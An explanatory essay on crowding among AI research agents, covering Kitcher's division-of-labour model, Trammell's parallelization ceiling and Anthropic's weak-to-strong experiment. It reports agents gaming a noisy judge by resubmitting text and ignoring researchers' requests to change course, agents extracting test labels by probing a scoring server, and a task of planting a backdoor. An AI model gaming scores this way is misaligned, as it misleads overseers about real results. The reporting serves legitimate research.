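# Whether centralized coordination of AI research agents removes the crowding problem

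## What crowding is when the researchers are copies of one model

When AI systems do research, crowding means that more of them work on one line of inquiry than its returns justify, while other lines get too few. Two papers on quantum cryptography are a small and unusually clear example. On 23 July 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted a proof that their field had wanted for several years. Just over three hours later, Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted a proof of the same result. Both sides credited the central idea to the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Neither side knew about the other's work, according to *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, an account from Ananth's university, UCSB. Ragavan had sent a draft to one of Ananth's students, who noticed the overlap and put them in touch.

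The problem is to encrypt a single bit in a quantum state so that an attacker cannot split the ciphertext between two accomplices who both recover the bit once the key is revealed. The accomplices can always succeed half the time by agreeing on a guess, and a good scheme keeps their success rate very close to that. In both papers the key is a random string of Pauli operators (elementary measurements on quantum bits), and the sender prepares a state on which that measurement gives +1 for a zero and −1 for a one. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, called the other team's construction and proof "essentially identical" to his own, apart from the argument for one lemma. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026) merges the two efforts and includes both arguments for that lemma. Ragavan's version also uses about twice as many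 keys, which lowers the proven upper bound on the accomplices' advantage over guessing by a factor of roughly 1.4 (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026, *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*). These two differences are about all that the second effort added to the first on the main theorem.

The shared model doesn't explain the whole coincidence. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month, as Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reported. A table in the merged paper credits the AI with the approach and the proof, but not with asking the research question. Existing research also suggested the idea. Anne Broadbent, who helped to found this line of work, had published a very similar scheme with collaborators earlier in the year, and she told Scientific American that in hindsight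 it was "an obvious thing to look into". Botteron and colleagues reached the same family of schemes from their own idea, which dates from May 2026, though they proved only partial security for it. The shared model plausibly explains why both efforts had the same construction and, one lemma aside, the same proof within about two weeks of the talk, even though they used the model differently. Ragavan steered it by hand in two-hour stretches, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside software from UCLA that helps models to pursue and criticise solutions.

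Two teams at different universities had no arrangement for dividing the work. A single laboratory with thousands of agents could make one. Whether that would be enough to remove the crowding problem depends on how the agents come to agree in the first place.

### How copies come to choose alike

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had such agents work on ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without greatly reducing the model's general ability. An agent with a task like this has to choose a direction, which is a line of work broad enough to include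 many specific ideas. For example, a particular formula for weighting the training data is one idea within the direction of reweighting that data.

An agent's choice of research direction depends on its learned prior, which is the set of expectations it acquired in training about which problems and methods are worth trying. Human researchers have such expectations too, but they get them from different teachers and different failed projects. Copies of one model share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any input. Two copies given the same task and the same literature therefore have the same probability of proposing each direction, and they can choose the same one without exchanging messages. Text generation involves some randomness, so the copies will not always give the same answer, but the same direction is the most likely choice for each of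 them.

Suppose a problem has twenty directions worth trying. The model proposes one of them half the time, four others a tenth of the time each, and the remaining fifteen a tenth of the time in total, split equally. If ten copies choose independently, on average five will work on the most likely direction, and the ten together will cover between four and five directions. Ten agents choosing independently with equal probability would cover about eight on average, and ten agents assigned different directions would cover ten. Adding copies increases coverage only slowly. With a hundred copies, about fifty work on the most likely direction, and each of the fifteen least likely directions still has about an even chance of being left out. If the model never proposes a direction, no copy will work on it, however many copies there are.

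The evidence is uneven on how steep the priors of real models are. A stark example comes from *ResearchGym* (2026), which tested agents on real AI research problems. On continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones, agents produced four methods named SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. All four combined a small set of add-on weights with a penalty for disturbing whatever mattered to earlier tasks. Every one of the more than twenty runs examined on this problem followed the same recipe. The prompt strongly encouraged agents to search the literature for inspiration or propose many ideas, but they rarely did.

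Outside research tasks, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that when one model answered the same open-ended prompt repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, even at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) fairly objects that answers to one prompt resemble each other because they share a subject, so 0.8 means little without knowing how similar answers are when they express different ideas. It also repeated a well-known experiment from the earlier paper, in which metaphors about time from 25 models had seemed to fall into just two clusters. With a more recent set of models, it found more than two clusters for each of the twelve topics it tested.

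Different starting information makes copies of one model less likely to converge on the same idea, but some still do. For a pilot in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a model generated one direction for each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI. Two pairs of researchers got directions that converged on the same theme, uncertainty estimates for clinical images, and the other twenty got directions that nobody else had. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) took up the prediction that a shared model makes researchers' analytical choices more alike, which nobody had tested directly on agents that carry out whole empirical studies. Its subtitle begins "Methodologically Diverse", a hint that agents can vary more than the theory predicts. Crowding is probably near its worst when twenty runs use the same recipe.

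### What a repeat is worth

Once one paper was public, anyone could use the theorem as often as they liked, so the second paper gave nobody a theorem they lacked. A second identical car, by contrast, lets another family drive to work. Economists who study parallel research projects start from the fact that knowledge can be reused this way. If a laboratory doubles its agents and the new ones redo what the old ones did, it pays twice for one set of results.

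Two experiments that agree are better evidence than one, and where attempts often fail for accidental reasons, it makes sense to run several. But a repeat is a good check only if the two attempts would go wrong in different ways, which is less likely when both are made by copies of one model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that on tasks without clear criteria of success, research agents will produce systematic errors that nobody detects. A copy of an agent that made such an error is likely to repeat it, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. The cryptography case had a stronger check that did not rely on the models' judgement. Ragavan released a version of his main proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and the merged paper also has a Lean version.

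### Duplication and omission

Crowding covers two problems, duplication and omission. Duplication occurs when two or more agents do substantially the same work, so the repeat adds little. Omission occurs when no agent tries a worthwhile direction, either because none proposed it or because all of them rated it too low. The continual-learning runs in *ResearchGym* are a clear case of duplication, with twenty-odd runs using the same recipe. A supervisor who read the proposals could stop this immediately by keeping one and assigning the other agents different work.

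Omission is harder to notice, since work that nobody did leaves no trace in the logs. Ragavan describes a near miss in his own sessions. He asked the agents (the Ultra system runs four in parallel by default) to brainstorm and pursue a range of approaches. In the first few rounds they mostly used sum-of-squares methods, a standard technique that another group had recently applied to a similar scheme. The upper bounds they proved on the accomplices' success fell slowly but stayed clearly above one half. Ragavan pushed them to look instead for a proof from simple spectral bounds, which limit how much the matrices in the problem can stretch a vector. The complete proof came in the sixth round.

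If he had worried only about duplication, he could have given each agent its own variant of the sum-of-squares approach. No two agents would have repeated each other, but the spectral proof would still have been missing. Ananth and colleagues explain that their argument uses an infinite series and so does not translate directly into a simple sum-of-squares proof, although they do not rule out another route to one.

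This is limited evidence, however, because Ananth and Sahai got essentially the same proof from the same model in a different software setup, and the merged paper credits the approach to the AI. The model was therefore capable of finding the spectral route, and Ragavan's agents may simply have needed more rounds or a different prompt to find it unaided.

### Agents' ideas against human papers

On a larger scale, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares 219,655 ideas from research agents with papers by human scientists. Tang and Yang grouped papers from 12 fields, from medicine to sociology, into 155 research areas by their shared references. Within each area they drew sets of five related papers from 2020 to 2025, and each agent had to propose a research idea based on one set.

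The study used five agent frameworks, the software that organises a model's work. The simplest was a single prompt. AI Scientist has the model criticise and revise its own idea, ResearchAgent plans the problem, method and experiments in stages, Agent Laboratory simulates a conversation between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between competing hypotheses. All but the single prompt could search for further literature. Each framework ran on five language models. Four were open-weight models of 8 to 35 billion parameters, much smaller than those a leading laboratory would use. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was used for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs because of its cost. All the prompts asked for novelty, some emphatically, such as Agent Laboratory's request for an idea "unlike anything seen before".

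To measure how widely the ideas spread, Tang and Yang first had a language model reduce every idea and every human paper to a research question and a method. An embedding model then turned each of these short texts into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Exploration breadth is the average of this distance over all pairs of texts in a research area:

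Breadth = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ (1 − **e**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ)

Here *n* is the number of texts, **e**ᵢ is the vector of text *i* scaled to length one, and the sum counts each pair once. A second measure, exploration distance, is the embedding distance from an idea to the average of the five papers it started from. For comparison, Tang and Yang used later human papers that cite at least one of those five.

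| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The breadth of the agents' ideas was 7.5% lower than that of the human papers. The gap appeared for every framework, for every model (GPT-5.4 was the narrowest, though its sample was small), and in every field except mathematics. The gap is modest, and it is weak evidence of duplication because breadth is an average distance between ideas, and duplication barely affects it. If a thousand ideas consisted of 500 identical pairs, half the effort would be wasted, but only 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs would be identical, so the average distance would fall by about 0.1%. Lower breadth means that the ideas are closer together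 overall, which has more to do with ideas the agents miss than with ideas they repeat.

The gap in distance is larger, and it held in all twelve fields. Part of it probably arises because the agents had to build on all five papers, whereas a human paper counted as a successor if it cited one of them, perhaps in passing. Distance also depends on the framework. Ideas from the single prompt were closest to the starting papers, at 0.265, and those from Agent Laboratory were farthest, at 0.382. That difference is larger than the average gap between agents and people.

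The study's most useful evidence on omission is its breakdown of what was new in each idea. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. Language models also did this labelling, and three of them agreed unanimously on about three quarters of the cases. Agents told to be original mostly kept the question and changed the method. If a laboratory removed every repeated method from such a collection, it would still be missing the questions that the agents hadn't asked.

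*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds the gap in a somewhat different place. It compared agents' proposals with human papers from 2026 and found that the agents did reach the directions people were pursuing. However, the proposals matched the papers on problems and motivations many times more often than on approaches and research plans, so the gap was within those directions. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can invent a method that is missing from its five starting papers but is still not the one human researchers went on to use. But they mean that even a complete list of directions would not guarantee that agents cover the approaches and plans within each direction.

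These distances don't measure whether an idea is good. Random nonsense would score very well on breadth, and two proposals can have almost the same wording but differ in the one detail that makes the experiment work. Agents who gather on the best available direction crowd it only once its returns fall below what they could get elsewhere, and embeddings can't measure those returns. Tang and Yang tried to estimate value by scoring each idea on the citations of the twenty human papers nearest to it, and the agents' ideas scored 21.3% below the human follow-on papers. This proxy is weak. When tested on human papers, its correlation with the citations they had actually received was about 0.16. It also favours directions that are already popular, which is a problem when testing for neglected ones. Nobody carried out the ideas to see which worked.

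### When the same run starts again

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, found that agents drifted apart surprisingly little when they did research for hours rather than proposing it in a page, even though different early results could have sent runs in different directions. Its report, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents work on one task for about sixteen hours and submit a couple of hundred findings, each scored on a leaderboard. Agents in a run can read each other's findings, so agreement among them is weak evidence about their priors. Agreement between separate runs is stronger evidence, and the team repeated two of its tasks.

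In one task, the agents had to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and make it survive later training. Submissions immediately reached the official metric's maximum, which made it useless. The agents wrote harder tests, worked against those instead, and produced a correct and useful result. The researchers had not expected this and restarted the task with one fewer agent. The new agents also concluded that the metric was useless, built stronger attacks, and tried strategies equivalent to the first group's.

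Both runs of the other task went badly in the same way. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, and language models judged the drafts. The judges' scores were noisy, and the agents soon learned that they could resubmit the same text until it got a high score by chance. They largely stopped looking for evidence. The second run used a different Claude model (Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5) and allowed sixteen hours instead of six, but the agents did the same thing. Although nobody had suggested it, the agents in both runs also chose the same odd statistic as their main evidence, the percentage of code contributions to Inspect, a framework for evaluating models, that Claude had written.

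Two tasks with one rerun each are weak evidence, and the tasks themselves explain some of the agreement. Any competent agent would notice a metric stuck at its maximum, and a noisy judge rewards any agent for resubmitting. The task explains less of the agreement on the Inspect statistic, because there are a great many ways to argue that case and nothing in the task pointed to this one. That agreement seems to come from a prior shared by two models from the same developer. The agents' habits persisted even when the researchers left comments during the first run of the blog-post task asking them to try new things. The agents made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement in the score, and went back to resubmitting.

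## The argument that a single coordinator can spread agents across directions

A comment that asks agents to try something new still leaves the choice of direction to them. A laboratory that owns the agents can instead appoint a coordinator (a person, program or model) to assign each agent a direction from a list of candidate directions. If the list includes reweighting the training data, changing the architecture and generating synthetic examples, the coordinator assigns some agents to each, regardless of what they would have chosen themselves.

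The argument that a single coordinator can remove crowding has four premises. The laboratory pays for all its agents, so it bears the cost when two of them do the same work. It can see what every agent is doing. The agents have no careers or credit to protect, so they go where the coordinator sends them. And the coordinator knows enough good directions to keep them all usefully busy. Replacing human researchers with agents makes the first three premises easier to accept, but it does not by itself give the coordinator enough good directions.

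### Where to send the next agent

The question of how to divide a workforce between rival lines of research is older than AI. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) introduced it with an imaginary version of a dispute in eighteenth-century chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the old phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and at noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, all of them work on phlogiston in the morning and none of them do once the news has spread. No individual has reasoned badly, but with the evidence so nearly balanced, a ruler who wanted the community to reach the truth would have kept some chemists on each theory. Copies of one AI model, given the same evidence, are much more like these imaginary chemists than the real ones, who took about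 thirty years to abandon phlogiston.

Kitcher made the problem exact with a second story, in which chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or they can guess and build models, and any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays. So all of them use X-rays, and they never find the structure. To work out a better division, Kitcher gave each method a return function, the probability that it produces the answer if *n* people work on it. In the simpler of his two versions this is

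*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If *N* people are available for two methods, the best number to put on the more promising one is

*n* = *N*/2 + (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*

The community should start from an even split and move some people towards the better method. It should put everyone on one method only if that method is far more promising, the workforce is small, or the methods respond slowly to effort. At the best split, one more person would add the same amount to either method. A coordinator should therefore send the next agent where it would add most, even if another direction has better prospects overall.

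Suppose a laboratory has 12 agents and four directions, A, B, C and D. The coordinator believes that they hold a result with probability 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.02. Call a direction live if it really does hold one. Each agent on a live direction finds the result with probability 0.5, independently of the others. With *n* agents, a direction yields *p*(1 − 0.5ⁿ) expected results, which is Kitcher's function with *k* equal to ln 2. Each further agent on a direction therefore adds half as much as the one before it:

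| Agent on the direction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Second | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Third | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Fourth | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Fifth | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

The coordinator sends the first agent to A, where it adds 0.300. A second agent on A would add only 0.150, so the coordinator sends the second to B and the third back to A. Once it has placed all 12 agents, A has five, B has four, C has three and D has none, and the expected number of results is 1.13. If all 12 worked on A, as copies would if each picked the best direction, the expected number would be 0.60, because A can hold only one result and the first few agents will very probably find it if it exists.

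Most of the gain comes from moving some agents off A. Four agents on each of A, B and C would also give about 1.13, and three on each of the four directions would give 1.07. A coordinator therefore doesn't need very accurate probabilities for the directions it already takes seriously. If one direction is twice as likely as another to hold a result, it should get just one more agent. But the laboratory would need fifteen agents before the rule assigned any to D.

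Sending agents one at a time fails when a direction needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's other return function, progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people are at work, and then levels off. A simple version adds a direction E that holds a result with probability 0.3. Four agents on E are certain to find the result if it is there, but fewer than four find nothing. The first agent sent to E adds nothing, so the one-at-a-time rule never sends anyone. Moving four agents together, two from A and one each from B and C, would lose 0.11 expected results elsewhere and gain 0.30. Kitcher saw the same difficulty in human science and thought that laboratory directors could help, since a director who changes method takes the whole group along. A coordinator with full control of its agents can easily move a group, provided it compares moves of whole groups as well as of single agents.

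### What one owner can do that a profession cannot

Even without a coordinator, human scientists don't all work on the most promising direction. Kitcher attributes this partly to their desire for credit. He imagined a community in which everyone wants a prize for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A crowded method is less attractive because each person using it has a smaller chance of winning. If 12 such scientists faced directions A to D, with one prize for each result, they would settle with seven on A, four on B and one on C, since nobody could then improve their own chance by moving. The expected number of results would be 1.07, slightly below the coordinator's 1.13.

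They fall short because a scientist who joins a crowded direction mostly reduces colleagues' chances of winning and adds little to the chance that anyone succeeds. The seventh person on A has about an 8.5% chance of winning that prize but raises the expected number of results by only 0.005. A laboratory that pays all 12 researchers does not care which of them wins, so it would move that person to C. Single ownership thus corrects the incentive to duplicate. This was also true of human laboratories, and agents strengthen the effect mainly because one owner can run so many of them.

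Agents that don't care about credit are easier to direct, but they also lack a motive that leads ambitious scientists to choose different methods. In the example, twelve copies that follow their best guess get 0.60, so a coordinator can help them much more than it can help scientists competing for prizes. The size of the difference depends on the numbers chosen here. Kitcher's scientists also know how many people are working on each method, while real scientists know this only roughly.

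Agents' work is easier to monitor than people's. A research group may keep a project secret until it publishes, whereas a laboratory can record every prompt, experiment and result its agents produce. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that new copies can start with identical weights and the same information, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks this could make agents much easier to coordinate than people. But with thousands of agents, another model will probably have to read the logs and recognise when two differently worded projects are the same.

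Agents are also easier to reassign than human researchers. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift even though geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from a few people doing this, but no one had assigned them to it, so geology depended on their stubbornness. A laboratory can have an agent work on an unpopular theory even if the agent rates it as unlikely. It can also assign a new copy to a different field every day, whereas Kitcher notes that the difficulty of retraining may keep human scientists from changing fields. Trammell adds that AI models, unlike human researchers, will presumably not be tempted to leave and found a competitor.

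An agent with no career to protect may still drift from the direction the coordinator assigns it. The agents in Arcadia Impact's blog-post task had no reputations at stake, and they still went back to resubmitting old text after researchers asked for new ideas. Their learned habits had some of the same effect that ambition or pride might have on a person. A specific assignment is a stronger instruction than a comment asking for novelty, and experiments with assigned directions can test how well agents follow one. For now, it is reasonable to expect agents to obey better than tenured professors, but the premise also requires them to keep working on the assigned direction after several hours of disappointing results.

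### How long the list has to be

Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" with "complete control" of the scientists and an "unerring eye" for the merits of theories. A laboratory that owns its research agents comes close to complete control of them, but owning them doesn't make it an unerring judge of theories.

Kitcher anticipated the objection that nobody knows the probabilities his model requires. He replied that philosophers make the same kind of idealisation when they assign numbers to how well evidence supports a theory, and that scientists do have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method. This is a fair defence for methods that everyone already knows about. As the example showed, rough numbers are enough to divide agents sensibly between A, B and C. But Kitcher's model begins with a given set of rival methods, and scientists can't work out what is missing from the set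 by sensing that one of them is overcrowded.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg, working with Ryan Muldoon, used a different model. His project description, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, treats research approaches as points in a landscape whose height is their scientific value. Scientists don't know the landscape at the start and learn its shape by exploring it. A coordinator in Kitcher's model can calculate the best division before anyone begins work, whereas in Weisberg's some of the work has to go into finding out what there is to divide. Research at the frontier of AI surely looks more like Weisberg's model, since early results often suggest directions nobody could have listed beforehand.

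The 12-agent example also shows how much the expected total depends on the list of directions. The four directions together hold 1.22 expected results, so adding agents cannot raise the total above that. Doubling the workforce to 24 raises it from 1.13 to 1.21. Keeping 12 agents and adding a fifth direction as promising as C, with a one-in-five chance of holding anything, raises it to 1.24.

A larger workforce therefore needs a longer list of directions. Suppose the laboratory wants every agent to add at least 0.025 expected results. A direction like C then has room for three agents, so a thousand agents would need more than three hundred such directions. A few good ideas from a director can keep a human group of a dozen people busy. Automation makes it harder to assume that the coordinator has enough directions to assign, because the number of agents can grow much faster than the number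 of directions anyone knows to be worth trying.

Large human projects have faced the same constraint. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) examines when a huge, directed effort like the Manhattan Project could speed up the arrival of very capable AI. One condition is that researchers can see several approaches to each likely obstacle, so that separate units can try them simultaneously and the failure of one doesn't stop the project. Investment generally has less power to speed up a project when known sub-problems have to be solved in sequence. Another condition is quick feedback, which lets a project test approaches and change course. Feedback also matters for a coordinator, since an early failure on A should lower A's probability and free agents for other directions. The 12-agent rule assigns agents once, but a real coordinator could reapply it after every batch of results.

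### How many agents a coordinator can use at once

Even with a long list of good directions, a laboratory might not be able to use every agent it can afford. Economists' usual models leave this possibility out. They allow for diminishing returns, partly because researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes. But they assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor. If that factor is 1.4, going from ten researchers to twenty makes progress 1.4 times as fast, and so does going from one million to two million. In these models, enough researchers can therefore make progress arbitrarily fast.

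Trammell thinks this is implausible, and his example is a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and probably repeat the process several times. A simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once would help, but someone has to build it first. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", the means of dividing research work, carrying it out, coordinating it and putting the results together. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer:

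Effective research input = min(research effort available, effort that parallelization technology can use)

The coordinator in the argument is a parallelization technology. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents so that one project can productively use more computing power.

He gives two reasons why the ceiling remains finite in AI research. First, some computations have to wait for earlier ones. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each training run. Second, agents have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from one another's results, spread themselves over promising directions and combine what they find. A coordinator that assigns directions deals with part of this second problem. It still has to turn a thousand separate findings into one better system, and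 two improvements that work well alone may interfere with each other.

The move from people to easily copied agents could raise the ceiling a great deal, and Trammell expects it may produce "a large one-time jump". He also says that instances of today's models are much less cognitively diverse than human teams, which he calls a severe limitation. Identical weights make it easy for the coordinator to bring a new agent up to date, but they also make the agents think alike.

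This ceiling differs from one that appears in other models, where people must still do some of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), unlimited computing power still leaves research capacity at no more than

*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where *L* is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below one, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If σ is one half, the bound is four times *L* when AI can do half the tasks and a hundred times *L* when it can do 90%. It grows without limit as AI takes over the last tasks. Trammell's ceiling would still be there after AI had taken over all of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supports him on this point, since it expects that each improvement will run into constraints that require some minimum amount of time, however fast the researchers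 work.

What the ceiling means for progress depends on how quickly it rises. Trammell asks this about an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI systems discover better algorithms, the algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers discover still better algorithms. He separates three cases, all of which assume that the conventional model would predict an explosion:

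- If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs, the explosion goes ahead as the conventional model predicts.
- If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

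In these cases, the coordinator has to keep getting better at assigning work. A method that prevents duplication among a hundred agents might fail among a million. The laboratory could have agents research better coordination, but Trammell observes that this research faces the same constraints as any other. He doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion, only that whether it does depends on a quantity that has "barely been studied".

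To study it, he proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem for the same fixed period and measuring how much progress each population makes. The fixed period is meant to separate the diminishing returns to working in parallel from the increasing difficulty of the problem as researchers use up its easier improvements. As the problem, he suggests making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could see how many agents it takes before extra ones mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change that number.

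Trammell's technical paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests looking at the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which programmers compete to train NanoGPT as fast as possible. If the improvements behind successive records are separable, different people could have found them simultaneously. If some work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order, and a coordinator could not have saved much time by assigning them all at the start.

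Some of the groundwork for Trammell's experiment exists. In an April post, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorted the speedrun's records by how deep the idea was and where it came from. The Muon optimizer, a new way of updating the model's weights, originated in the speedrun, while other records came from installing an existing library or changing one setting. These categories don't establish which improvements depended on which. In a July post, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and proposed comparing agents with people at different budgets. That measures the return to money, but Trammell's experiment would need to vary the number of agents working at once, since one agent working for a hundred days and a hundred agents working for one day could cost the same and make very different progress.

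The experiment would be a favourable test for a coordinator, because training time is easy to measure and bad ideas fail quickly. On its own, though, it would reveal little about crowding. If progress stopped rising at 500 agents, they might be repeating each other, they might have run out of directions, or the experiments might be taking too long. Recording the direction of every experiment would help to separate these causes, as would a comparison group in which a coordinator assigned different directions from the start.

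### Duplication between laboratories

A coordinator can direct only its own agents. It could not have influenced the two cryptography papers, whose authors worked for themselves. It also cannot direct separate users who ask one model for a promising idea, or rival laboratories, even if each one coordinates its own agents perfectly.

Suppose two laboratories each have 12 agents and the same beliefs about directions A to D. Both follow Kitcher's rule and send five agents to A, four to B and three to C. This is the best possible division of labour within each laboratory, and each expects to find 1.13 results. Together they expect to find only 1.19 different results, so the second laboratory adds about 0.06 to what the first would have found alone. Putting all 24 agents under one coordinator would raise the expected total only to 1.21, because the two laboratories have more agents than are useful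 on these four directions. They would gain far more if the second laboratory had a different list of equally good directions.

Neither laboratory has much reason to arrange this. A company that keeps its discoveries secret still needs its own copy of a result its rival already has, so duplicating the work can be worth paying for even if it is wasted from society's point of view. Cheaper research may make the problem worse. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models firms that innovate by combining existing ideas, and in the model automation may lead firms to combine ideas that are closer together than before. Automation makes distant ideas relatively easier to combine, but this can be outweighed by two other effects: it lowers the cost of research, which attracts more firms, and it changes how quickly new discoveries replace old ones.

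## What happened when agents were given different directions

A coordinator is useful only if agents work in the directions it assigns, and if a team spread over several directions achieves more than a team that chooses for itself. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that bears on both conditions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set two teams of nine agents to work on the same problem. They gave each agent in one team a different starting direction and gave the other team none.

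### Nine agents with starting points and nine without

In the weak-to-strong supervision problem, a small model reads pairs of chat replies and labels the better reply in each pair, often wrongly. A larger model trains on those labels, and the researcher tries to make it more accurate than the small model. The set-up stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

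The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

Score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the larger model, the student, reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23.

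The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, could share findings and code with its teammates, and could submit predictions to a scoring server any number of times. The starting directions were deliberately vague. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, one agent is advised to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to think about reweighting the training data. The agents then chose their own ideas and experiments.

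The team with directions reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The team without directions improved more slowly and finished at almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.69.

To see how widely each team had spread, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method, such as self-training, data filtering and changes to the loss function. At each step they calculated the team's idea entropy:

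*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the agents working in family *i* at that moment. If nine agents work in nine different families, each share is one ninth and the entropy is 3.17 bits, the maximum for nine agents. If six work in one family and the other three each have a family to themselves, it is 1.45 bits. If all nine work in the same family, it is zero. The agents with directions stayed spread out, while those without soon gathered in a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

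Nine agents that moved together from family to family would have zero entropy at every step, even if they eventually tried all eleven families. Entropy is also a poor guide to what the agents overlooked, because Claude has to file anything outside the ten named families under "other", and a direction that no agent thinks of doesn't affect the number.

Wen and colleagues supplied the directions themselves, so their experiment tests whether assignment works with a list made by people. It does not test whether a model could make an equally good list, although a pool of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance led to much worse results. The researchers also assigned directions they expected to fail, and agents succeeded in many of them. In a method that Wen and colleagues call "alien", an agent scored each training example by how well its label fitted the patterns in the larger model's internal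 representations, trained on the better-scoring half, and reached 0.75. A coordinator that assigned only directions it rated highly would have had fewer chances of such unexpected successes.

The agents also needed freedom in how they pursued a direction. In preliminary runs, the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, coding and testing, and the agents did worse. They could no longer run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full training run.

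### How much the Anthropic result supports

Each condition had only one team. Wen and colleagues calculated the 90% confidence intervals around the entropy curves by resampling the agents within each team, so the intervals don't show how much a second team would have differed from the first. Because teammates shared their findings, one lucky discovery could also have raised the scores of all nine. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* described the different starting directions as critical for success. That is too strong for a comparison of two teams, particularly when the team without directions also beat the human researchers easily.

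The task was also well suited to giving agents different directions. A server scored every submission automatically, and each training run took less than two hours, so an agent with a poor direction could find out quickly and try something else. Anthropic chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation. Assigning an agent to a poor direction would be a bigger setback where results take months or people disagree about what counts as success.

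Automatic scoring also encourages cheating. Some agents worked out the correct label for a test example by changing only that answer and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. Even without cheating, unlimited submissions let agents tune their methods to the test, and a team exploring more directions has more chances to find one that happens to suit that test.

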